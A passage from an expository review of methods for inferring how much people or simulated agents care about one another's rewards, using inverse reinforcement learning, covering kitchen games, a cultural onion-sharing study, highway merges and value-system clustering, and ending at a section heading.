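Partners with the same tastes cause a similar problem. Suppose Bob and Carol act differently but both like a clean counter, and in every situation they are equally well off on average. Alice keeps the counter clean. She may care about her partners or just like a clean counter, and if neither partner cares about her, both explanations fit her behaviour equally well in every group. The rank condition doesn't exclude this case, because it compares what partners do, not how well off they are. An exact match is unlikely,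 but the closer the partners' tastes are, the more data the observer needs. The proof also covers each of the three corrections separately, so it leaves open whether some combination of them could work.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also state that quantal response equilibria are unique, but the stew example has more than one. The error has little effect on the theorem, because its equations hold at every such equilibrium. It matters more for methods that predict behaviour from a candidate set of rewards. Such a method could reject the correct rewards if it predicts the stew for a pair who settled on soup.

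### Two methods of estimation

The rank condition is hard to check in practice, so Villin and Dimitrakakis use two Bayesian methods that work with whatever groups are available. Both methods start with a prior under which people's own rewards follow a bell curve, every λ between −5 and 5 is equally likely, and β is uncertain. They search for likely combinations of these values by moving up the slope of the posterior probability with random noise added.

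The direct method extends Bayesian IRL to several actors. For each candidate set of own rewards and λs, it computes the equilibrium in every group, then the probability of the recorded actions under those equilibria. This is slow because each step of the search requires computing new equilibria, and the method can run into trouble when a group has more than one equilibrium.

The policy-oriented method first estimates how each person behaves in each group from the record alone. It then scores candidate rewards by how far that behaviour is from a softmax response to what the others were doing. It doesn't need to compute an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one the group settled on.

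If the true λ is 1 and Alice's own reward for passing is 0, she passes under 1 per cent of the time with Carol. A candidate with a λ of 0.5 predicts 18 per cent, and one with a λ of 0 predicts 95 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between each prediction and her true behaviour, is 0 for a λ of 1, about 0.19 for 0.5 and about 3 for 0. The program adds these distances over situations, takes the person with the largest total in each group, and treats candidates with smaller totals as more probable. Villin and Dimitrakakis call this score the policy stability gap. They also tried an imitation gap, which measures how much anyone could gain by changing their policy.

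### Results in random games

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. Four simulated agents played in groups of three, which made four possible groups. Each method received 200 records of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split among the four groups. The table gives the average squared error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

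| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two earlier multi-agent methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to include λ. MAAIRL extends the adversarial method described earlier to multiple agents. Neither could combine data from several groups, so the gap between 0.855 and 0.024 reflects both a better method and more varied data. With one group each, the comparison is between 0.855 and 0.352. Using four groups instead of one then cut the policy-oriented method's error by a factor of almost 15, and its error in own rewards by a factor of about seven.

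The direct method did almost as well with one group as with four, which doesn't fit the idea that one group isn't enough to separate λ from own rewards. The prior probably supplied the missing information. It limited own rewards to between 0 and 1 and favoured some values over others, which rules out many of the alternatives. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on own rewards very broad or very narrow, both methods estimated both quantities poorly. So even with several groups, the estimates depended partly on the observer's prior assumptions.

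In smaller games with four players and a pool of six agents, one group was not enough for any of the methods, but five groups improved the estimates substantially. Splitting a fixed amount of data between more than five groups had a drawback, because the observer saw less of each. In further tests, estimation was also hard when the agents' behaviour was almost random or almost perfectly consistent.

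The error of 0.024 is relative to random guessing, and the error is larger in units of λ. The true λs were spread evenly between −5 and 5. If random guessing means drawing from the same range, the typical error in λ was about 0.6 with four groups and 2.4 with one. Qi and colleagues measured a much narrower range of λs in people, so an error of 0.6 could be enough to mistake a friend for an acquaintance.

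### A machine with adjustable altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The chefs could pass ingredients or block the pot. One valued delivering soups, another cooking and delivering, and the third only cooking. All three ranged from slightly hostile to indifferent, with λs between −0.25 and 0. Each method used 1,000 records, either from one pair or from all three.

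Villin and Dimitrakakis tested whether a machine could use the inferred rewards to behave in ways that none of the chefs had shown. The machine replaced one chef and acted on that chef's inferred own reward plus a chosen λ times the partner's inferred own reward. The partner acted only on their own true reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied the machine's λ from hostile to altruistic and compared the partner's results with those of an ideal machine that knew everyone's true rewards.

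With all three pairs, the policy-oriented method followed the ideal machine closely over the whole range. Its error in the partner's results was 0.025, compared with 0.330 for the same method with one pair and 0.450 for MAMQL. Behaviour cloning, which copied the chef and had no λ to adjust, had an error of 0.548.

When the machine used MAMQL's estimates, raising its λ did not make the partner better off, and sometimes made them worse off. λ is the weight the machine puts on its estimate of what the partner wants. If that estimate treats some of a chef's hostility as a goal of his own, such as wanting the pot blocked, a higher λ will make the machine block the pot more often.

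Most of the improvement in this kitchen came from seeing more pairs. The policy-oriented method's error in λ was 0.076 with one pair, hardly better than MAMQL's 0.080, and 0.008 with three. Even that may be large for these chefs. If random guessing again means drawing from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a difference of about 0.26 in λ, roughly the whole range that their true λs came from. The machine could still help because it chose its own λ and needed only a good estimate of what its partner valued, which is easier than judging how kind that partner was.

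### How much the simulations support

Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated agents that followed the model exactly. The agents' behaviour came from quantal response equilibria, and their total rewards had the assumed form. The observer was given the transition probabilities but not β, and it correctly assumed softmax choice. Villin and Dimitrakakis used no neural networks, and the computer's memory limited the kitchen to 3,420 situations. They ran the random games with ten random seeds and the kitchen with five. These results show that the method can recover λ when its assumptions hold. The cooks in Oliveira and colleagues' game were people, who may satisfy none of those assumptions.

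The assumption that λ is constant is probably the most serious. The method infers Alice's concern by changing her partner, but her concern may depend on who the partner is. Suppose her λ is 1 towards Bob and 0 towards Dan, who likes onions just as much, so she passes to Bob but not to Dan. An observer that assumes a single λ can't explain this, and will settle on an intermediate value that is wrong for both. If it allows a separate λ for each partner, each new partner adds an unknown as well as evidence. It would then do better to watch Alice and Bob together in different circumstances, for example when his pot is full.

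Reciprocity is also a problem because the model does not account for who helped whom earlier. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest making λ depend on past events, but they have not tested this.

### Choosing what to observe

An observer may not need to recover a reward exactly. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) requires only strategic identifiability, which means that someone who acts on the inferred reward does nearly as well as if they knew the true one, even though the other person responds to what they do. The paper studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds with a softmax choice.

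They prove that watching one fixed pair of policies can fail even this weaker test. In a kitchen version of their counterexample, Alice works at the left or right stove. Her colleague knows how often she uses each, but he must pick a stove without seeing which one she has chosen. He may want to help her or to avoid her. If she uses each stove half the time, he has no reason to prefer either, so he also goes to each half the time. Even an unlimited record of their choices would look the same under both motives.

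Now suppose Alice always works on the left. With the payoffs from the proof and a β of 5, the helper goes left 92 per cent of the time and the avoider 8 per cent. If Alice wants her colleague on the left, she should work on the left if he is a helper and on the right if he is an avoider, but she can't tell from the old record which he is. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, however long the record is, no method can guarantee with a probability above one half that her loss will stay below a certain level.

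They have the leader vary her policy deliberately. After an initial exploration phase, their algorithm repeatedly chooses the policy whose response should reveal the most about the follower's remaining unknown rewards. The leader's loss falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observed responses, so four times as many responses halve the loss. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulation in which rangers chose patrols and poachers responded, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that were given equilibria to learn from.

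The guarantee covers two players who each make one choice per round. It holds when the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer knows β, and the follower responds to the leader's current policy without trying to mislead her. The initial phase can be very long, since the proof has it growing exponentially with β and the size of the rewards. Bergerault and colleagues leave games with many situations, such as the kitchen, for future work.

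A third-party observer can't vary Alice's policy in this way, but it can recognise that a long record of the same two people following the same routine may not be enough to distinguish help from avoidance.

### When people misjudge what others want

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the members of a group know one another's own rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other well, and say that otherwise behaviour would change as people learned about one another. But people can misjudge each other for years and still cooperate successfully.

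Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built simulated agents that never see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then estimates how well another agent is doing by predicting the reward it would itself get from the events it sees happening to that agent. Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a built-in concern for others, such as a weight on their average outcome or a dislike of inequality, and trained them in three games.

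In one game, five agents can escape through a door that opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at once. An agent gets a reward of -1 for pulling and 10 for leaving, so the best total is 17, with three agents pulling and two leaving. Agents without concern for others never learned to pull. The best versions of the new agents reached 17, as did agents that saw everyone's true rewards.

In another game, some agents must clean a river without reward so that apples will grow for everyone. The new agents produced about as many apples as agents that saw true rewards. When they also disliked inequality and estimated future rewards, they produced more, and their worst-off member received over twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards were misleading here because an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will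 soon have apples too. In the third game, where agents must leave some apples so that more can grow, agents that saw true rewards achieved the higher total.

The agents in these tests mostly valued the same things, so each agent's own tastes were an accurate guide to the others'. Mohamed and colleagues also tried the river game with two of the five agents valuing each apple twice as much as the others did. The agents still cooperated, and their total was similar to that of agents that saw true rewards but more evenly divided. However, the agents that valued apples more did not get more of them in any version. The experiment doesn't show whether relying on their own tastes leads such agents to help in the wrong way.

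Mohamed and colleagues built the concern into these experiments, so they did not infer anyone's λ, but the experiments suggest one way an observer could go wrong. Suppose Alice has a λ of 1 and assumes that an onion is worth 1 to Bob, as it is to her. Bob's own behaviour shows that it is worth 2 to him. An observer that assumes Alice knows this will see her give up at most 1 to provide him with 2, and will estimate her λ at 0.5. If Bob hardly cared for onions, the observer would make the opposite mistake and think her unusually generous. To get her λ right, the observer has to estimate both what Bob wants and what Alice believes he wants. Seeing Alice with more partners won't settle this if she judges all of them by her own tastes. It would help to see what she does after Bob tells her how much he values onions.

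## What has been learned from human behaviour

Unlike the simulated cooks in the previous section, real people don't behave exactly as the observer assumes, and nobody knows their true λ, so researchers have to check inferred preferences some other way. Oliveira and colleagues, who built the onion kitchen from the first section, tested whether IRL could detect a difference in helpfulness between two groups of people. Driving researchers have mostly tested whether estimating concern for others improves predictions of where cars will go.

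### Two groups in the onion kitchen

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States online, of whom 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help more because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist. Each participant played three 60-second rounds without knowing that the cook in the other half of the kitchen was a bot.

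In rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easy side, close to the onions. The bot showed an exclamation mark to ask for help whenever it walked past the shared counter empty-handed. In round 2, the participant and the bot swapped sides. A randomly chosen half of the participants played with a bot that left onions on the counter for them, and the other half played with a bot that kept its onions for itself.

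In round 1, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24. The difference was statistically significant (P < 0.001), but individuals within each group varied much more than the group averages differed. The standard deviation was 0.21 among White participants and 0.28 among Latino participants. By round 3, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

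Participants whose partner helped them in round 2 shared about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as they had in round 1. Those paired with the selfish bot shared about as many as before. Because help was randomly assigned, this is the experiment's best evidence of a causal effect. Both groups had by then walked the long route to the far onions, so sympathy from that experience can't explain the difference between them. The participants who got help may have wanted to return it, or they may have taken the bot's behaviour as the norm. Some may not have understood what the counter was for until then.

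### From onions to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues used only round 1 for training. They cut each record into traces, each starting when the player picks up an onion and ending when she puts it in her own pot or on the shared counter. This gave 2,958 traces, about ten per participant, and 476 of them (16 per cent) ended at the counter. They removed the moments when the player stood still.

They then trained one reward function on the Latino participants' traces and another on the White participants'. They trained two more as reference points, one only on traces that ended at the counter and the other only on traces that ended in the pot.

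Each reward function was a small neural network with 18 inputs that the researchers chose by hand. Six inputs give the player's position relative to the onion store, the counter and the stove. Four give the direction she is facing, and another four show whether she is on the shortest path to the stove with an onion in her hand. The last four show whether there is an onion on the counter, whether there are onions in her pot, whether she is holding an onion, and whether the other cook is holding one. The researchers adjusted this list partly in response to the training results.

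The training method was the deep version of maximum-entropy IRL described earlier, with a reinforcement learning program to find the policy in each round.

To compare the results, Oliveira and colleagues defined a sharing ratio. They rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

sharing ratio = (average reward per step on the way to the counter) / (average reward per step on the way to the pot)

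The ratio was higher for the Latino reward function than for the White one, and both lay between the two reference points. Both functions gave a high reward for onions in the player's own pot. The Latino function gave more reward than the White one for an onion on the counter or in the other cook's hands.

The sharing ratio differs from both λ and the probability of sharing. Rescaling removes the effect of multiplying every reward or adding a constant, but not the effect of potential shaping. In the small kitchen from the section on identifiability, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same behaviour but have sharing ratios of 0.83 and 0.89. Potential shaping is more limited in the onion game, where rewards depend only on the situation. But the network's inputs include the player's position and whether she is on the path to the stove, so it can still assign reward for being on her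 way somewhere.

The evidence behind the reward for an onion in the other cook's hands is weaker than it seems. A trace ends when the player lets go of the onion, so it never shows the other cook picking that onion up. If the other cook is holding an onion during a trace, he either fetched it himself or took it from the counter after an earlier pass. The traces therefore contain only indirect evidence about the other cook receiving the onion, which is what a caring cook would want to happen.

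### New kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards would transfer, without further training, to six new layouts made by moving the player, the onion store and the counters. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, about as many in one, and more in two. The Latino reward function had the higher sharing ratio in all six, and both functions had fairly high ratios where helping took fewer steps.

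The pattern is in the expected direction, because a cook who cares should help more when helping is easy. But the ratio is an average per step, so if most of the reward comes at the end of a trip, a shorter trip to the counter gives a higher ratio whatever the player values. No people played the new layouts, so the test can't show whether Latino and White players would differ there, or by how much.

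### Keep or Donate

The other transfer test replaced onions with money. In "Keep or Donate", the system starts with 5 units and another agent with 2. Each loses 1 unit at most steps and 2 units at one step in five, on average. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the system receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2. At each step the system can keep its money or donate 1 unit, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

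The system's income averages 1.25 units a step and its expenses average 1.2, so it has little to spare. The other agent has the same expenses but receives 0.25 a step, and without donations it has no money most of the time.

The rewards came from the onion game. The system got 1 for each step on which it had money, and a second amount for each step on which the other agent had some. This second amount was 0.08 with the White reward function, 0.27 with the Latino one, and 0 and 1 with the reference functions. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The system then used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, to learn when donating would increase its total reward.

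A simplified calculation shows how these weights lead to donations. Suppose one unit keeps either agent in money for one more step. If the system gives the unit away and later runs short because of it, it loses a reward of 1 and pays the penalty of 1, a total of 2. If w is the weight on the other agent's having money, donating is worthwhile when

w > 2 × (the chance of missing the unit later)

The system should donate only if that chance is below 4 per cent with a w of 0.08, 13.5 per cent with a w of 0.27, or 50 per cent with a w of 1. It should therefore give mostly when it has plenty and the other agent has run out, which is what Oliveira and colleagues saw in their example episodes. Over 100 episodes, the system with the Latino weights donated more often than the one with the White weights. It still did when the researchers doubled the episode length or changed the odds of a large expense.

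This order is unsurprising given the two weights, since a larger w makes donating worthwhile in more situations. The researchers transferred the weights from onions to money by hand, and this step is doubtful. They treated "the other cook has an onion" as a case of "the other agent has the resource", and "onions in my pot" as a case of "I have the resource", though they could have used "I am holding an onion" for "I have the resource" instead. They left out the reward for an onion on the counter, although it was also higher in the Latino function.

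These decisions affect the weights used in the donation game. The Latino participants shared 1.7 times as many onions per soup as the White participants, but the weight taken from their behaviour is 3.4 times as large. This isn't necessarily an error, because rewards don't have to be proportional to behaviour. But the network had divided the credit for sharing among several inputs, and the donation game used only one of them. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias, and they leave learning general features from data to future work.

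### Other explanations for the difference

The two groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino participants. Men shared more than women in round 1. Oliveira and colleagues put the effect of gender at about 10 per cent, double the cultural effect. After controlling for gender, age and political orientation, they still found that Latino participants shared significantly more than White participants.

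That supports a real difference between the groups, but the observer learned from the uncorrected traces. If men shared 0.1 more onions per soup than women, the gender imbalance would account for about a quarter of the gap between the groups, and if they shared 0.2 more, it would account for half. The "Latino" reward function may therefore partly reflect the greater number of men in that group.

Participants' pay did not depend on their score (on the main platform, it was two dollars for about ten minutes), so passing an onion lost them some points but no money. The researchers say that this may have increased the difference between the groups. It also limits what can be inferred about λ from a pass, because giving up something of little value shows only that λ is above some low number, and people who would share points may not share wages.

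The participants also changed during the experiment. Round 3 came only two minutes after round 1, but an observer trained on round 3 would have inferred a more altruistic reward function for the people who had just received help. The model cannot represent this kind of reciprocity because none of its 18 inputs records who helped whom before.

No people played "Keep or Donate". Oliveira and colleagues say that people's donations might not match the system's, in which case the system would be culturally misaligned. They cite evidence that Maasai men in East Africa play an economic trust game differently when the experimenter presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing a game differently can change how people give, switching from onions to money may too. The researchers add that their game was simple, had low stakes and offered one obvious way to help, and that they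 studied only two groups and one kind of behaviour.

In a University of Washington announcement, senior author Rajesh Rao said he thinks the method would scale with a greater amount and variety of data from each culture. Variety is more promising than amount, because more traces from the same kitchen would give a more precise estimate of the same 18-input reward function, with the same gaps.

The experiment shows that IRL can identify which of two groups of real people shared more in the game it observed, but a count of the onions had already shown this. Oliveira and colleagues accept that simply copying each group would also have reproduced its average behaviour. They argue for learning rewards on the grounds that rewards carry over to new situations. So far they have compared the transferred behaviour only with other trained systems, not with people.

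### Drivers who make room

Driving offers far more data, and drivers' choices have real consequences. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used recordings of traffic on Highway 101 in the United States to estimate how much drivers care about one another. They studied 92 merges from a slip road onto a congested road.

They used the angle from research on social value orientation. A driver with angle φ values an outcome at

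cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward)

so λ is tan φ, as before. The rewards depend on such things as delay, comfort and the distance between cars, and Schwarting and colleagues learned them from the traffic data by IRL. Then, for each possible angle, they calculated how both cars would drive in a Nash equilibrium, and favoured the angles whose predicted paths came closest to the real ones. They repeated this as the merge went on.

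The test measured how well the model predicted the cars' positions. The table gives the average squared error relative to a simple model in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Model of the drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Others are obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other and are selfish | 0.947 |
| Each has one fixed angle during the merge | 0.821 |
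| Each has an angle that can change during the merge | 0.753 |

Adding concern for others helped more than adding interaction alone. But the fixed angle was chosen to fit each merge best, and an extra adjustable number usually improves a model's fit. Letting the angle change from moment to moment further improved the result from 0.821 to 0.753.

This last gain makes it harder to treat the angle as a measure of the person. In the main example, a highway driver seems selfish two seconds into the recording, when she leaves no gap for another car. At five seconds she drops back to let it in, and the estimate becomes prosocial. Once the car has merged, she closes the gap and the estimate returns to selfish. An angle that rises and falls within a few seconds describes a manoeuvre rather than a stable trait, and it can improve predictions without showing how much the driver cares about others.

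Schwarting and colleagues tested their estimate of the angle in a simulation where they knew the true value was 80 degrees, close to pure altruism. The estimate was poor and uncertain while the cars had little effect on each other. It quickly became accurate during the merge, then drifted away from the true value afterwards. The method can therefore find the right angle if the drivers follow the model, but only from the few seconds when one driver's choices matter to the other.

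They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers already on the highway (P < 0.002). Merging drivers may be more competitive people, or they may look competitive only because their lane is about to end. If the learned rewards understate how badly a driver needs to get in, the observer will mistake that urgency for a wish to beat the other driver. The same person might look competitive on the slip road and prosocial a minute later, when someone else wants to join. The study doesn't rule this out, because it didn't follow the same drivers through both roles.

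### Later estimates from traffic

In *SocialTraj*, Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025) used Bayesian IRL to estimate the angle from three seconds of motion, then used it to predict the next five. On recordings from American highways, their best predicted path was off by an average of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 for the strongest earlier method. On German highways, the figures were 0.24 and 0.31. Zhou, Peng and Ma report that the changing estimate of the angle improved accuracy by itself, but the comparison with earlier methods doesn't show how much it contributed, because their system also generated paths in a new way and was given one car's planned path.

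Their worked example shows that such an angle can be a poor measure of concern. One driver wants to move into a lane where another is driving slowly. The slow driver's estimated angle rises from about 0 towards 135 degrees while he leaves room, then falls towards 22 degrees as he speeds up. The estimate for the driver who changed lanes also rises towards 135 degrees, after she has moved in and is accelerating away. Zhou and colleagues interpret the slow driver's 135 degrees as strong altruism. But their formula weights a driver's own reward by the cosine of the angle, which is −0.71 at 135 degrees, so such a driver would choose to be worse off even if nobody else benefited.

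Part of the problem may be that Zhou and colleagues count keeping a safe distance as a reward to other drivers (the "social reward"), when it also protects the driver who does it. A driver who keeps her distance only for her own safety will therefore seem to care about others.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses a formula to calculate the angle, which measures a player's altruism, from the two agents' motion at each moment. The player's reward to self includes how far their speed is from the human average. The formula is quick to compute, which is useful because inferring every driver's angle in real time is demanding, as *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes. But a player's measured altruism can change when they change speed for any reason.

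*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about herself and little about others, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. For example, weights of 1 and 0.1 on oneself and others give the same angle as weights of 0.1 and 0.01. The paper also points out that drivers usually can't know where another car is heading, so they can only care about things they can guess at, such as the other driver's safety and comfort. An observer that assumes a driver cares about the other driver's hidden destination will misjudge what she was trying to do for him.

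### Yielding without concern

Suppose braking delays a driver by 1 unit of time and saves the merging driver 2 units. If she brakes, the observer concludes that 2 sin φ is greater than cos φ, so her angle is above about 27 degrees and her λ is above 0.5. But suppose braking also spares her a risk of collision, and she would accept a delay of up to 1.5 units to avoid that risk. She would then brake even with a λ of 0, and an observer whose reward function leaves out the risk would wrongly conclude that she braked out of concern for the other driver.

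*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes merging in terms of the collision risk each driver perceives. This risk depends on the driver's plan for the next few seconds and her belief about where the other car will be, based on how it has been moving. She changes her plan if the risk rises above her personal limit, and goes back to driving normally once it has stayed low for long enough. Traffic rules and customs determine which driver has more reason to act. The model does not represent either driver's concern for the other's welfare.

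Nine pairs of people used a driving simulator in which each person controlled the speed of a car on one of two roads that joined. Each pair went through 11 starting arrangements ten times, for a total of 990 trials. A model of merging drivers reproduced who went first, how much room the drivers left, and how they sped up and slowed down. The simulated drivers crashed in 29 trials and the people in 28.

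Siebinga and colleagues fitted the model to the same drivers they compared it with. They told the drivers to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision. These instructions gave the drivers little reason to be generous, so the result doesn't show that drivers on real roads are indifferent to one another. It still shows that orderly merging, with one driver giving way, can happen without altruism, so giving way is weak evidence of altruism.

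Their model also drops the assumption that drivers are rational players of a game. The same team's earlier paper, *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021), tested a driver model learned by IRL against natural driving and found that its moment-to-moment control of the car did not match people's. Schwarting and colleagues also assumed that drivers choose simultaneously, because it is often unclear who leads. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) measured real interactions and found that drivers choose simultaneously in some, while in others they take turns or one consistently leads. An observer that assumes simultaneous choice may credit a driver with a concession when she was only following another's lead and had no opportunity to refuse.

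### One reward function for many people

Oliveira and colleagues learned one reward function from 190 people and another from 110. Pooling people's behaviour gives the observer more data than any one person could provide, but the resulting reward function may not describe any individual in the group.

Suppose half the people in a town have a λ of 0 and the other half a λ of 1. Each can either keep $5 or give a stranger $10, and chooses by softmax with a β of 1. About half of all choices will be gifts. An observer that assumes everybody has the same λ will estimate it at 0.5, which is wrong for every person in the town. It will also mispredict the town's overall share of gifts if the size of the gift changes.

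| Stranger receives | Share who really give | Share predicted with a λ of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 37% | 12% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $20 | 50% | 99% |

If the observer could also adjust β, lowering it would improve the fit to these choices. The observer would then describe the townspeople as erratic, even though each is very consistent.

The onion data probably contain a mixture of this kind. In both groups the standard deviation is larger than the average, and nobody can share fewer than zero onions, so many people must have shared few or none while a minority shared a lot. Group membership is also a poor predictor of how much an individual shares. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61 per cent of the time. A kitchen robot that assumed each person matched their group's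 average would misjudge many of them.

Averaging can also hide differences in people's own rewards. If the observer assumes that all drivers have the same own reward, it can explain why one yields and another doesn't only by giving them different angles for concern for others. A driver on her way to hospital will then seem less caring than one out for a Sunday drive.

### Learning several value systems

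An observer can instead look for groups in the data. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people roughly agree on what serves a given value but differ in how much weight they put on it. The paper calls a set of weights a value system. The observer has to learn the shared meaning of each value, the weights for each group, and who belongs to which group.

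The program alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices and adjusting each group's weights to fit its new members. This process can get stuck on a poor solution, so the program keeps a collection of solutions and sometimes alters one at random, for instance by adding or removing a group.

They tested it on a survey of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had stated a preference between two routes nine times. The values were speed, low cost and comfort. A route with fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains counted as more comfortable.

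| Group | People | Largest weight | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 388 | Comfort, 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Comfort group | 262 | Comfort, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time group | 88 | Time, 0.70 | 79.7% |
| Cost group | 38 | Cost, 0.89 | 81.6% |

The single value system predicts four choices out of five but gives no weight to time or money, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that Swiss travellers don't mind what they pay. Using three groups raises the share of choices predicted only to 84.5 per cent, but it gives 126 people a value system that includes what they seem to care about most. The groups also fit information the program had not used. Business trips made up 23 per cent of journeys in the time group and 9 per cent overall, while shopping trips were about twice as common in the cost group as in the whole sample.

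The large weight on comfort may be partly an artefact. In 28 per cent of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter interval between trains, and the program could score either as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that it scored them in whichever way fit the choices. The number of groups is also uncertain. The program always used the maximum number allowed, which ranged from two to twelve. The researchers' own score for how well groups fit their members and how much they differ from one another was highest with two groups. They preferred three because two groups predicted hardly more choices correctly than one.

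The travellers were choosing trains for themselves, so none of these weights measures concern for anybody else. They also answered questions on a survey, so the program had an exact record of their options.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the team's earlier approach to tasks with many steps. Each agent compares pairs of possible courses of events, indicating which it prefers overall and which better serves each value. The program then groups the agents and learns a policy for each group.

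The researchers chose comparisons because they consider it risky to learn from behaviour alone, since the learned rewards may identify the best course of action but rank the others wrongly. Asking people to compare the alternatives could establish the right order, although people may give kinder answers than their behaviour supports. The tests used simulated agents in artificial problems, so they don't show whether people can answer such questions reliably.

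In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) combine preference comparisons with inverse reinforcement learning from observed behaviour to learn what each value means and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested this in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road simulation, the values tended to be correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. Concern for others would be similarly hard to infer wherever helping is also the easiest or safest thing to do, as it often is when a driver brakes.

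| Study | What the observer learned from | Data from people? | Separate preferences for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion game | Observed play | Yes | Two groups chosen in advance |
| Highway merges | Observed driving | Yes | Each driver |
| Train travellers | Stated choices | Yes | Groups found in the choices |
| Societies in simulated tasks | Stated comparisons | No | Groups found in the comparisons |
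| Agents in simulated tasks | Comparisons and demonstrations | No | Each agent |

None of these studies used records of real people's behaviour to identify groups that differed in their concern for others. The onion records are an obvious candidate, but they contain only about ten onions per person. If two equally common types of player pass 10 per cent and 30 per cent of their onions, a player who passes none out of ten has a 93 per cent probability of being the less generous type. The probability falls to 76 per cent if she passes one and 45 per cent if she passes two, at which point the observer can hardly tell. More rounds would provide more data, but in this experiment a single round with a generous partner changed how much people shared.

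## The evidence needed before an inferred preference is trusted

Suppose an observer has watched Alice pass onions for a month and estimates her altruism weight λ at 0.6. Somebody should test that estimate before a machine acts on it. The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding, and each can catch mistakes that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What can still be wrong |
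|---|---|---|
| Recovering known rewards from simulated actors | A faulty method | People may not behave like the simulated actors |
| Predicting unseen behaviour better than a plain copy does | A reward that doesn't fit the behaviour | Other rewards may fit equally well |
| Predicting behaviour after costs, layout or partners change | A habit, or a reward tied to one kitchen | A motive that the changes didn't affect |
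| Getting a similar estimate from other behaviour models | A result that depends on one assumption about mistakes | An error that all the models share |
| Agreeing with an independent measure | A quirk of one task | A rival motive present in both tasks |
| Agreeing with the people themselves | An account of their motives that they would reject | People may flatter or misunderstand themselves |

### A good copy with a bad reward

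Researchers usually test a method in simulation first, because that is the only place where anybody knows the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, shows how a method can fail even this test while seeming to pass it. In their task, a small object had to get round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. They used adversarial IRL, which trains an imitating policy and a reward function together, and gave it 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations.

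The imitating policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Two versions of the method scored −5.43 and −5.05, compared with an average of −5.19 for the policies trained on the true reward, where a score closer to zero is better. Gleave and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards in the same maze, and these scored −27.3 and −30.7.

The learned rewards were apparently reasonable along the routes the imitators took but misleading elsewhere. A new policy explores at first, so it depends on the reward being right in places the expert never went. Anyone who checked only whether the system behaved like the expert would have accepted both reward functions.

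More data from the same setting would not necessarily help. Because of potential shaping, several reward functions would still fit Alice's behaviour even if one of them perfectly predicted what she does with her next thousand onions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds that a test on held-out data checks a reward only in situations like those in the data. But a machine that acts on the reward will seek out situations where the reward is high, including those where it is high by mistake.

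Held-out prediction is still worth testing, provided the comparison includes a policy that copies the behaviour without inferring a reward function. If the copy predicts just as well, the inferred reward has not yet proved useful. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen, the copied policy was closer to the ideal machine's policy (an error of 0.188) than the policies from two of the three reward-learning set-ups (0.254 and 0.340). Only the third, their own method with three pairs of chefs, did better, at 0.082. Yet copying came last on how the other chef fared, which is the more relevant measure for a machine meant to help somebody.

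### Rival explanations for one helpful act

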